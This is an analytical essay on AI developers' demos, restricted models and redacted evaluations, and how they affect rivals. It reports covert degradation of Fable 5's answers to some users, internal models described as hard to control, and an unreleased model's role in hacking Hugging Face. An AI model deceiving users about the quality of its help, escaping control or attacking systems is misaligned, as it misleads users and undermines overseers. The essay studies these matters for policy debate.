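| Kling (Kuaishou, China) | 6 June | 112 | June, by application | Earlier interest; formal project apparently began after the preview |
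| Dream Machine (Luma) | 12 June | 118 | Same day | Unclear |
| Gen-3 Alpha (Runway) | 17 June | 123 | July | Public video tools since 2023 |

At least three of the companies had started work long before Sora, although five launches in under two months look like a response to it. On the day of the preview, VentureBeat's *OpenAI unveils video AI model Sora capable of generating 60-second videos* already listed Runway, Pika, Stability AI and Google as competitors. Google described Veo as the product of years of work and named W.A.L.T among its predecessors. *OpenAI just shifted the generative AI battle to Hollywood* (Robison, 2024) pointed out that Runway had spent years refining its video models. Runway's chief executive, Cristobal Valenzuela, greeted Sora with "Game on", which is evidence that the company felt challenged but doesn't show whether it released Gen-3 any sooner as a result.

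When Shengshu's chief scientist, Zhu Jun, presented Vidu in April, he said that Sora had turned out to closely match his team's technical approach, and that this had made the team more determined to continue. His group had published a transformer for diffusion models in September 2022, slightly before Peebles and Xie, so Sora gave the group confidence in a method it already had.

Kling is the best evidence that the preview sped up a competitor. Its developer, Kuaishou, runs one of China's largest short-video apps. According to 司库财经's July 2026 column *BAT同台投资30亿美元，可灵完成视频生成最高融资*, the company formally approved the project only after Sora's preview and set a June deadline. Gai Kun, who led the project, told the new team that they would build the first video generator people could actually use, and that it would surpass Sora. The team was obscure even within Kuaishou, and many of its chips did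 not come from Nvidia. It saw the project as its only chance to get noticed and expected to lose its resources if the product was mediocre.

The column celebrates a funding round and retells the story second-hand, so the story may be somewhat polished. eWeek's *This Chinese AI Video Tool Just Reached 60M Users, Competing With Sora* (2026) also says that Kuaishou turned to video generation after Sora's unveiling. But Wan Pengfei, who heads the team behind Kling, gave a less dramatic account in *Exclusive Interview with Kuaishou’s Koling* (Guan, 2025). He said that Kuaishou had followed video generation from early on because it knew the market and its creators' needs, and that Kling emerged with a new round of technical breakthroughs. Pandaily's *From GIF Maker to AI Pioneer* (2025) adds that the company wanted to help its mostly amateur users make better videos.

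These accounts are compatible. Kuaishou already had reasons to want a video generator and people who understood the field, and Sora's preview probably led it to commit to building one. The preview also gave Kuaishou a technical direction. TechNode's *Kuaishou unveils Sora-like model, claims it can generate two-minute videos* (2024) reported that Kuaishou's website described Kling's technology as similar to Sora's.

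It is harder to say whether Kling matched Sora in June. Maginative's *Kuaishou Unveils Kling* described Sora's videos as still clearly more realistic, while Pandey, in *Chinese Sora Alternative Blows Everyone’s Mind*, thought Kling's were better in many cases. Reviewers couldn't run Sora, so they were comparing Kling with clips that OpenAI had picked. When Sora came out, it made videos of up to 20 seconds, compared with a minute in the preview, and OpenAI admitted in *Sora is here* (2024) that it often got physics wrong. Competitors may have spent the spring trying to match something better than the product OpenAI could afford to sell.

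### How much time silence could have bought

Suppose Kuaishou would not have committed until somebody showed a convincing system, and would then have needed the same 112 days. If OpenAI had said nothing until December and Google had still shown Veo on 14 May, Kling would have come out around 3 September, 89 days later than it did. If Vidu's April demonstration would have been enough to persuade Kuaishou, the delay would have been 72 days.

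Both figures assume that Google and Shengshu would have kept to the same dates without Sora. If every rival had been waiting for OpenAI, silence until December could have delayed Kling by the full 298 days, to the end of March 2025. That seems very unlikely, because Google and Runway had already done so much video research. If Kuaishou was about to approve the project anyway, as Wan's account allows, silence would have delayed Kling very little. The most plausible delay is under three months for Kling and less for companies that were already committed.

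Interconnects gives some support for a larger effect across the field. It wrote that Sora's videos had removed "a sort of mental block" because many researchers had expected something like this to work but did not know whether existing data and computing power were enough. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here*, from 2025, similarly describes the original Sora as the first time video generation began to look as if it was working. Within about a month of the preview, groups at Peking University and the company HPC-AI Tech each launched an open project to reproduce Sora, both with "Open-Sora" in the name. But Interconnects was observing the field from outside, and it also thought that competitors had learned a good deal from OpenAI's published details and from ordinary talk around Silicon Valley.

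OpenAI got little lasting business from being first. By early July 2024, five months before OpenAI released Sora, over 500,000 people had applied to use Kling, according to TechNode's *Kuaishou’s text-to-video model Kling introduces new short video generation feature* (2024). OpenAI released a second version of Sora and a social app in September 2025. *Sora将关停,全球AI视频赛道迎来新阶段*, an article by 肖, 李 and 任 in China's *Global Times*, put the losses at about $1 million a day. On 24 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, and the product was gone by 26 April. Fudan University's *After the Wave* (2026) attributes the closure to operating costs, competition and changed priorities. That July, investors valued Kling at $18 billion, according to 魏's *快手装不下180亿美元的可灵AI* (2026). By then, ByteDance and Alibaba had overtaken Kling in at least one ranking.

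The early preview can't have caused all this. Video was expensive to generate, and a company that badly needed its computers for other things would probably have made the same decision without a preview. Still, Kuaishou got much of the benefit of a demonstration that OpenAI paid for.

### The image generators of 2022

Image generation had gone through a similar sequence two years earlier, and faster. On 6 April 2022 OpenAI showed DALL-E 2, which made pictures from written descriptions, and gradually let people in from a waiting list. On 23 May Google published a paper on a comparable model, Imagen, but released neither the code nor a public demonstration, citing the risk of misuse and the biases in its training data. Stability AI and its academic partners released Stable Diffusion with open weights on 22 August, 138 days after DALL-E 2's preview and 91 days after the Imagen paper.

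OpenAI dropped the waiting list on 28 September, 37 days after Stable Diffusion came out. OpenAI said it could do this because it had improved its safety systems. Competition was very likely a reason too, since anyone with a good graphics card could now make pictures at home without OpenAI's filters.

The two previews probably did less to produce Stable Diffusion than these dates suggest. Its central idea, running diffusion on a compressed version of the image, came from a paper that researchers in Munich and Heidelberg and at Runway had posted in December 2021. Its training images came from LAION-5B, a public collection that appeared a week before DALL-E 2. It interpreted prompts with part of CLIP, a model whose weights OpenAI had released publicly. The developers kept that part fixed during training. In their documentation, they compare this choice to Imagen but don't say they got the idea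 from Google. Stable Diffusion therefore included a component from an earlier release of weights, but took at most a design choice and some urgency from the withheld models.

Misuse was the main stated concern in 2022, and the restrictions worked against it for a few months, until a less cautious group finished a model it had started before either preview.

### Two days at the mathematics olympiad

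On 19 July 2025, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high-school students. It scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. The model worked in ordinary language, under the contestants' time limits and without tools or internet access, and three former medallists graded its proofs. OpenAI published the proofs but said that it did not plan to release anything with this level of mathematical ability for several months.

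Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later, with grades from the olympiad's official coordinators. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said it had waited because the organisers wanted AI companies to let independent experts verify the results and the students celebrate first. OpenAI's Noam Brown replied that an organiser had asked his company only to wait until after the closing ceremony, and that it had done so.

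Nobody could have built such a system in two days, so neither announcement helped the other laboratory reach gold. DeepMind gained no time by briefly staying silent, and it lost the headlines. It was hardly behind in other respects. On 1 August it gave paying subscribers a faster, weaker version of its model, which it rated at bronze-medal level on the same problems, and gave the full version to a small group of mathematicians.

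Rivals also learned only a little about feasibility from OpenAI's announcement, because DeepMind had come within one point of gold in 2024 with systems that relied partly on a formal proof language. The 2025 models were new in working in plain English. In late November, 131 days after the announcement, DeepSeek released an open-weights model with a gold-level score on the same problems. DeepSeek had been publishing research on mathematical reasoning since early 2024, so the announcement may have changed its schedule but is very unlikely to have suggested the goal.

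### The case for showing early

OpenAI usually justifies making its systems public by citing iterative deployment, which means releasing gradually stronger systems instead of keeping them private until they are very powerful. In a February 2023 essay, Altman argued that a gradual transition gives people and governments time to understand what is happening, adjust the economy and write rules. OpenAI used the same reasoning when it released Sora in December 2024, saying that society needed time to work out norms and safeguards. The Sora 2 team repeated the argument in Sequoia Capital's interview *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, saying they preferred releasing the current model to waiting for a more powerful one.

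The argument depends on two claims. One is that people respond much more to what they see than to what experts predict. The other is that mistakes do less harm while the systems are weak, so society should make them early.

In 2024, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which intended to release nothing until it had built an AI far beyond human ability. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said he now put more weight on showing AI to the world gradually and in advance. He argued that very powerful AI is so unlike anything in daily life that even people who work in the field struggle to imagine it, so somebody has to show it to them. He expected that as systems became visibly more powerful, governments would want to act, and competing companies would take safety more seriously and begin to cooperate on it. But he still saw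 an advantage in building privately, because a company without products is less exposed to market pressure.

The film producer Tyler Perry is an example of what Sutskever meant. A week after Sora's preview, Perry told the *Hollywood Reporter* that he had put an $800 million expansion of his Atlanta studios on hold because of what he had seen. People had told him that such technology was coming, but he didn't grasp what it could do until he saw the videos, even though he couldn't use Sora himself at the time. He also called for rules to protect workers in the industry.

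### What a preview costs the developer

Critics of previews can reply that Kuaishou learned from the same videos that warned Perry, and that OpenAI got little in return. It earned no subscriptions from Sora for ten months. It learned less than a company with a public product because, as Interconnects pointed out, developers make generation much faster and cheaper only through sustained use. Luma's Dream Machine was somewhat weaker than Sora, but people could try it, and Interconnects thought that mattered more. OpenAI got advice from its testers, a lot of attention and probably some help with recruiting and fundraising. VentureBeat's *With Sora, OpenAI highlights the mystery and clarity of its mission* dismissed the preview as hype for a product that wasn't coming soon.

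A preview is also a poor substitute for access if the aim is to prepare society. The public had ten months of warning about Sora, but only selected testers could use it during that time. OpenAI chose the clips, so the public couldn't find out how often Sora failed or how easily someone could use it to fake a video of a politician. Altman's argument, taken at face value, supports releasing a limited product early more than it supports publishing selected clips.

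Even so, the public-notice argument is stronger than the critics acknowledge. Google and Runway already had video models and would have learned little from knowing just that a better one existed. Perry had already been hearing about the technology, but he learned enough from the preview to stop a construction project. The preview probably most helped companies like Kuaishou that had the money and staff to compete but had not yet committed to doing so.

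OpenAI could have reduced that help without giving the public less warning by publishing the videos and their known faults but withholding the technical report. Nobody outside the field needed to know about spacetime patches, recaptioned training data or how much a sample video of a dog improved with 32 times the computation. Kuaishou would still have had proof that such videos were possible and a reason to hurry, but it would have had to guess which of several published designs OpenAI had used.

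## Case record: Restricted models, weakened answers and redacted reports

When OpenAI previewed Sora, it showed everyone the same videos but let almost nobody use the system. In 2026 Anthropic was more selective. It let chosen organisations use one model, made another give weaker help to people developing AI, and showed an outside evaluator evidence that it then removed from the evaluator's public report. Both companies also used models they had not released to anyone. Of these decisions, only the weaker help and the removed evidence had the documented aim of not speeding up other developers.

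| Case | What the developer withheld | Who went without | Reason on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Use of the model | Everyone except chosen organisations | Misuse in cyberattacks |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Full-strength help with AI development | Users whose requests a filter flagged | Not speeding up developers who would break Anthropic's terms |
| Anthropic's "Model 2", August 2026 | Use of the model | Everyone outside Anthropic | Unclear |
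| METR's assessment of Anthropic, November 2026 | Most of the best evidence | Everyone except METR and Anthropic | Not speeding up other developers; commercial secrecy |
| The strongest internal models, November 2026 | Use of the models | Everyone outside Anthropic and OpenAI | Doubts that the models are safe |

### Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding security flaws in software and writing programs to exploit them. Anthropic gave access to about fifty organisations that build or maintain important software, so they could repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool. According to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic considered models of this class too dangerous for general release until it had better safeguards. On 9 June it released a model of this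 class, Claude Fable 5, to the public.

OpenAI had matched Mythos Preview long before then with GPT-5.5, which it released on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, gave both models its hardest cybersecurity tasks. GPT-5.5 solved about 71% and Mythos Preview about 69%, a difference well within the margin of error. Each model also completed a long simulated attack on a company network in a few of its ten attempts. The match may not have been exact, because Anthropic's claims rested largely on flaws that Mythos Preview had found in real programs, and these tests don't measure how well a model finds such flaws.

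OpenAI can't have built GPT-5.5 in response to Mythos Preview, because training a model of that kind takes months. The announcement may have affected when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 or how it presented the model's cyber skills. But if Anthropic had said nothing in April, OpenAI would very probably have reached the same ability at about the same time. The restriction could have hindered a weaker developer more if it hoped to train its own model on Claude's answers. But it can't have delayed that developer by much more than the 63 days before Fable 5 came out, unless Fable 5's safeguards blocked the answers the developer wanted.

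Rivals could also learn a good deal from the announcement. Anthropic published test scores and described how its researchers had found the flaws. They gave the model a program's source code on an isolated computer and asked it to look for a weakness. Leaked material indicated that Mythos Preview belonged to a new tier of models, larger than Anthropic's Opus models, and its price was five times as high. A competitor could reasonably guess that much of the improvement came from size.

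The restriction was meant to give defenders a head start, which required telling people about the danger, so none of this means that it failed. Governments could hardly have reacted to the model without knowing about it. Amodei later said that AI's power and risks had become undeniable, and that Mythos Preview was perhaps the most emblematic evidence of them.

The US government soon added its own restriction. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI*. The department cited national security concerns but did not define them. The order kept foreign competitors from using the models, but without a fuller explanation we can't tell whether that was its purpose.

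### Weaker answers for AI developers

When a user asked Fable 5 for something dangerous in biology or cybersecurity, the system openly passed the request to a less powerful model. Fable 5 still answered requests about cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models, but Anthropic deliberately made those answers less useful without telling the user. The company disclosed this in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, the document that describes its tests and safeguards.

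Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic. It wrote that enforcing its terms this way "avoids accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms". This is the most direct attempt to slow other developers among the cases in this period, although Anthropic withheld help rather than a demonstration.

Anthropic had a practical reason to hide the restriction. A user who gets a refusal can rephrase the question or try another company's model, but a user who gets a poor answer may not realise that a better one exists. In the worst case, that user may abandon a good idea, as the German physicists did with graphite after Bothe's faulty measurement. But a filter can't reliably tell a competitor from a student or a safety researcher, so innocent users could have wasted time in the same way.

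Critics noticed the paragraph within hours. Goldman quotes Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, calling the policy "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said it greatly strengthened the argument that companies use AI safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI argued that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same, so the frontier would still advance and power would become more unequal. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, worried about medical researchers who need to build AI tools.

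Anthropic apologised about a day after the release and said it would make the safeguard visible, but warned that more harmless requests might trigger the filter as a result. It did not say it would drop the restriction.

Howard's objection seems the strongest to me of these on the question of race dynamics, and a small example shows why.

Suppose Fable 5 would make any laboratory's research 1.5 times as fast. A large competitor whose own model makes it 1.4 times as fast would be about 7% slower without Fable 5 than with it. A university group whose next-best model makes it 1.1 times as fast would be about 27% slower. These figures are invented, but the restriction would almost always slow the weakest groups most and Anthropic's closest rivals least.

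The system card also showed those rivals that Anthropic considered Fable 5 good enough at AI development to be worth restricting, which is a reason for them to test their own models on the same work.

### METR's redacted assessment

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, spent eleven weeks examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

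The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different analyses, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. On a simple reading, if the pace doubled, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8 times the old rate.

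METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins with a notice that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, a letter to a parliamentary committee, the company's UK head, White (2026), also called the material highly commercially sensitive.

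The redactions could not hide the main result, because Anthropic had spent months publicising it. In June it published internal data on how quickly its models were improving, as To Vima reported. According to the data, its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. In July Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used that number to estimate that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of an Anthropic researcher. Kwa had to assume that the new code was as good as the old, and some colleagues disagreed with the estimate. In September Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing extremely fast since roughly the summer.

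METR's report added an outside estimate of the speed-up and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. A rival's managers could use both to justify spending more on AI agents for research. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that Anthropic removed the analysis of the individual bottlenecks. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI systems building better AI systems.) A rival therefore learned that the approach was working, but not what problems Anthropic had run into or how it had worked around them.

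The redactions resemble Szilard's silence about graphite more than Anthropic's silence about Claude in 2022, because the redactions kept details from competitors who already knew the general result. They probably made little difference to OpenAI and Google, which can study how AI affects their own research. A developer that was only starting to automate its research would have learned more from the missing pages. Nobody outside METR and Anthropic can estimate how many months those pages would have saved a competitor.

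### Models that stay inside the company

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed two models it had not released. One was broadly similar to Mythos Preview. The other, called Model 2, was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, and Anthropic planned to use it only internally. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* gives Model 2's lead over Mythos 5 on Anthropic's capabilities index as only 1.5 points, or about a month of progress. It also reports that Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5, on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's own researchers.

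Mowshowitz suggests that Model 2 might be specialised for internal work, too dangerous to release, or likely to speed up others if released. These are guesses, so Model 2 isn't a documented case of restraint toward rivals. The scores suggest specialisation, since a general improvement should have shown up more clearly on the index. The scores also revealed to competitors that Anthropic had a model much better at research than at most other tasks, and roughly by how much.

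By November the unreleased models were apparently much further ahead. In *AI employees sound alarm*, an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to make them safe enough to release. Some were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. People in and around the companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models internal, and whether to train new ones at all.

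Safety is the documented motive here. OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility began in training and covered its own use of its models. An unreleased OpenAI model was involved in the hacking of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, which shows that a model kept internal can still do damage outside the company.

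The companies disclosed what these models could do. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped to prove hundreds of other results. A proof is much stronger evidence of feasibility than a video clip. OpenAI could choose Sora's best clips and hide the failures, but a correct proof of a famous conjecture shows what the model can do, however many attempts it took. Rivals could learn from the proof that such a model existed and that mathematics was worth pursuing, but not how to build one.

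In November, Anthropic announced that it would delay training its next model, partly to improve the security of the model's weights, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Better security would make the model harder for a competitor to steal, but Anthropic presented the delay as a safety measure. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described the same announcement as a pause in the general release of new advanced models. The difference matters because a company that delays training has no new model to use, while one that delays only a release can still use the model itself.

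### What outsiders can't judge

Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, set out the main objection to internal-only models in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025). It warned that a company could use its best models to speed up its own research without outsiders seeing its progress. Governments might then notice a dangerous capability too late to respond, and one company might gain enough power to escape democratic control.

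The record of 2026 supports the concern that outsiders may not notice faster progress when companies withhold models. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The acceleration became clear only when Anthropic's internal models were included. Faster progress also widens the gap that each month of concealment creates. If progress runs at twice its former speed, a company that keeps a model internal for six months leaves the public frontier behind by what used to be a year of progress.

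The concern about power depends on how much the internal model speeds up its owner's research. Suppose laboratories A and B start level, and A's internal model doubles its research speed while B's own model multiplies its speed by 1.5. After six months, A has done twelve months of work at the old pace and B has done nine, so A has gained a three-month lead. If A had let B use its model, both would have done twelve months of work. A policy of sharing the model would therefore prevent this lead by speeding up the rival.

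*Could internal model transparency tame the AI race*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes requiring any laboratory that uses a model internally to let researchers at other laboratories use it too. Each company would then have less reason to build a model that is good at AI research, because its competitors would also benefit. The essay accepts that the rule would probably speed up the field in the short term by bringing lagging companies back into the race. It would also be hard to stop a company from offering rivals a weakened version or charging absurd prices.

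That approach is close to the opposite of withholding, and it depends on a guess about incentives. Even according to the essay, good coding models earn laboratories a great deal of money, so companies would still want to build them. The approach's short-term drawback is much easier to predict than its long-term benefit.

A wider lead could also be useful if the leader uses it for safety, as Bostrom argued. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges a tension in Anthropic's strategy, since a leading company has more influence on how others behave but "being ahead also accelerates the field". According to Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, Anthropic has begun waiting 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones. This limits how quickly an internal model can add to the company's lead, though two weeks is not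 long.

### Showing the evidence in confidence

Defenders of withholding reply that a company can show sensitive evidence to governments or evaluators who agree to keep it confidential, without making it public. Developers already do this to some extent. In early 2026 Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version of its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one containing only what the companies had approved.

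Amodei wants to go further by giving embedded evaluators access much like an employee's. Anthropic has begun working with some, and Amodei proposes that legislation require them.

Confidential access addresses much of Apollo's objection, because an evaluator can raise an alarm without publishing anything that would help a competitor. But the developer still has a lot of control over what the evaluator sees. Lorica notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models during the autumn assessment. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's February risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence, only some of which METR had seen.

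Governments have even less access, as far as is publicly known. In a parliamentary answer of 3 December (Reed and Elmore 2026, in *USA*), the British government said its AI Security Institute tests the world's most capable models before deployment. This is reassuring about models that companies intend to release, but the answer doesn't mention those they withhold.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report in November. White refused on 4 December, repeating that the information could accelerate other developers. White accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing. Byrne replied the same day that a good reason not to publish something doesn't justify keeping it from a committee that would treat it as confidential (Byrne,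 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). He asked for a copy by 11 December.

Byrne's argument is stronger. Anthropic had already shown the material to a non-profit, so it accepts that some outsiders can keep it confidential. Anthropic could reasonably worry that politicians leak more than evaluators do, but White doesn't argue that in the letter, and the company could have offered a reading room or an oral briefing. Mowshowitz similarly thinks the US Congress should see the full report, by subpoena if necessary.

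Another compromise is to publish conclusions without the methods behind them. This tells the public roughly what it needs to know and gives competitors little technical help, but the developer can soften a conclusion and nobody can check. The public version of Anthropic's August risk report described a large speed-up from AI, but put it below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a less certain estimate, centred just below two, and called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

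The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement, but Anthropic had set a factor of two as the threshold in its safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the redacted material, reached a similar view from METR's public report alone in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). This suggests that a report without methods can still support a useful conclusion. But the public could learn that Anthropic's August wording was too reassuring only because METR had seen the private version and was free to disagree.

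METR had also negotiated the right to say when Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. That seems a sensible minimum for any such report. Without this right, readers could not have distinguished a poorly supported conclusion from one with strong but secret evidence.

### What the law requires

US federal law has no general requirement that a company tell the government about an internal-only model. A 2023 executive order required developers to report very large training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. According to Amodei, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence has since advocated, but not required, embedded evaluators across the industry.

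The European Union's AI Act mostly regulates models that companies put on the market. Before releasing a very capable model, a developer must assess and reduce its risks, and the EU's AI Office can demand documents and keep them confidential. A developer must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed a set amount of training computation, which can happen before release. But the Act largely exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, so a company that keeps a model for its own research may have to tell the EU very little about it.

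California comes closest to addressing internal use directly. Its law SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. They must also send summaries of their assessments of those risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The law exempts these summaries from public records requests. Developers may remove trade secrets from the documents they publish, but they must describe and justify what they removed and keep the full version for five years.

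This is roughly the kind of confidential disclosure that defenders of withholding recommend, but the developer writes both the assessment and the summary. SB 53 does not require the developer to hand over the model, the test scores or the data behind an estimate like METR's.

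## Interviews and estimates: delayed papers from GPT-3 onward

AI developers were delaying and trimming their publications long before Anthropic redacted METR's report. In 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions of its language model GPT-2. It then held the GPT-3 paper for some months before publishing it in May 2020, and DeepMind took about a year to reveal a stronger model, Gopher. Two researchers asked insiders about these decisions. Shevlane's 2022 doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, drew on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community. Ben Cottier then tried to quantify the effects in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a series of posts from 2022 and 2023. The series is still the most detailed attempt to estimate how far one developer's disclosures sped up the others.

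### GPT-2 and its imitators

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 with a paper, striking samples of its writing and the smallest version of the model. It withheld the larger versions, saying it feared that people would use them to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk, and released them in stages until November. Competitors also influenced the announcement. About two weeks earlier, researchers at Google had written that a related design might one day generate realistic long articles. A senior OpenAI employee, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, recalled concluding that other companies were about to discuss the subject and that OpenAI should frame it first.

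Outsiders soon built their own versions. In May a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI presented a similar model for generating fake news, after about two months of work. In June a German undergraduate, Connor Leahy, announced that he had reproduced GPT-2 and planned to release it. He changed his mind after a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk, persuaded him that the field needed a custom of letting people take their time. His model also turned out to be worse than he had thought. Two graduate students at Brown University released a rough equivalent of the largest GPT-2 in August, and the software company Salesforce released a slightly larger model in September.

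Shevlane estimates that a malicious user had to wait four to seven months to download a model like the largest GPT-2. This is unusually close to a direct measurement of the delay caused by withholding the model, because anyone could have downloaded the weights in February if OpenAI had published them then. But the estimate applies only to people who wanted a finished model. A laboratory that could train its own had the paper and some of the code from the start.

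The restriction also made GPT-2 more attractive to copy. Leahy said OpenAI had surrounded the model with mystique, which made reproducing it "much cooler" for someone with a hacker's temperament. Google's cloud business gave Leahy and the Brown students free computing power. One of the students said Google wanted people to publish work that depended on its chips, so that companies building on that work would rent them. A company can therefore have a reason to help people copy a rival's withheld model even if it doesn't want the model itself. The students used about $500,000 worth of computing, most of it wasted, and thought a patient person could reproduce the model for less than $10,000.

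Still, several companies went along with OpenAI. Hugging Face and the Israeli company AI21 both held back large models until OpenAI had released its own. The chipmaker Nvidia published the code for an even larger model but withheld the weights, which Cameron attributed to worry about bad publicity.

### A deliberately dull paper

GPT-3 took more than 100 times as much computation to train as GPT-2, so students could not reproduce it. Cameron told Shevlane that the model had existed for a long time before the paper came out, and that delaying the paper was one thing OpenAI could do about "AGI stuff" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the range of human abilities). "But it's months, it doesn't really count," Cameron added. The wait was also tense, because another group might publish first and OpenAI would have lost out for nothing.

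Cameron didn't explain what the concern about AGI was. Shevlane inferred it from the debate around the company, where many people feared that researchers would learn to build AGI before they learned to make it safe. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had begun publishing less in 2018, largely to avoid helping others advance AI capabilities. The inference is reasonable, and if it is correct, the GPT-3 paper is one of the earliest cases of restraint toward other developers. But the only evidence for the motive is one anonymous employee's recollection.

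Cottier estimates that OpenAI deliberately delayed the GPT-3 paper by four months. He guesses that OpenAI finished the model in October 2019, seven months before publication, and that testing it and writing the paper took three of those months. Meta later took four months after training ended to publish OPT-175B, its GPT-3 equivalent. If OpenAI needed that long too, the deliberate delay would have been only three months.

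OpenAI also tried to make the paper uninteresting. Cameron described the aim as "a really big, dull paper", full of graphs and analysis. The paper gave little prominence to examples of what GPT-3 could write, and OpenAI published it without a blog post.

This kept public attention away for about two months. In June 2020 OpenAI gave early customers access to GPT-3 through an API, a service that lets other people's software send requests to a model. Google searches for GPT-3 peaked in the week of 19 July, after those customers began posting their results. Shevlane collected about 63,000 tweets from 12 to 22 July and found that mentions rose from almost none to about 900 every three hours. The most popular tweets showed GPT-3 writing working software. OpenAI's researchers had wanted to avoid publicity, but the company now needed customers for its product.

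The July surge is good evidence of what excites the public, and perhaps investors. It is weaker evidence of when other laboratories took notice, because their researchers could learn from a paper even if it was dull. Leahy, by then a full-time AI researcher, told Shevlane that before GPT-3 the field had looked down on simply making models bigger, and that OpenAI had destroyed this useful prejudice.

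### How Cottier made his estimates

Cottier spent about 500 hours studying nine models, including GPT-3. Seven of them were close enough to GPT-3 in design and ability to meet his definition of "GPT-3-like". He built a public database of each model's date, cost and team, and what its developer had published. He also interviewed or emailed about 30 experts, about 17 of whom had worked on large language models.

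Many of the results are educated guesses. Cottier gives most of them with a 90% interval, the range he thought had a 90% chance of containing the true value. He sometimes set it by asking himself what range he would bet on. These intervals reflect his own uncertainty and are not statistical margins of error like those in a survey. Rethink Priorities published the study with a list of its weaknesses: the numbers are often uncertain by a factor of ten, the cases are few, and all of them come from one branch of AI.

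### Six months for Google and DeepMind

Cottier's best guess is that knowing about GPT-3 sped up Google's and DeepMind's work on larger language models by six months, with a 90% interval of one to 18 months. Both laboratories already had the engineers, data and computers to build such a model. In Cottier's view, they were not convinced that it would be so useful, or that making models bigger would improve them so predictably. GPT-3 therefore helped them mainly by showing that such a model was feasible and by pointing out a direction.

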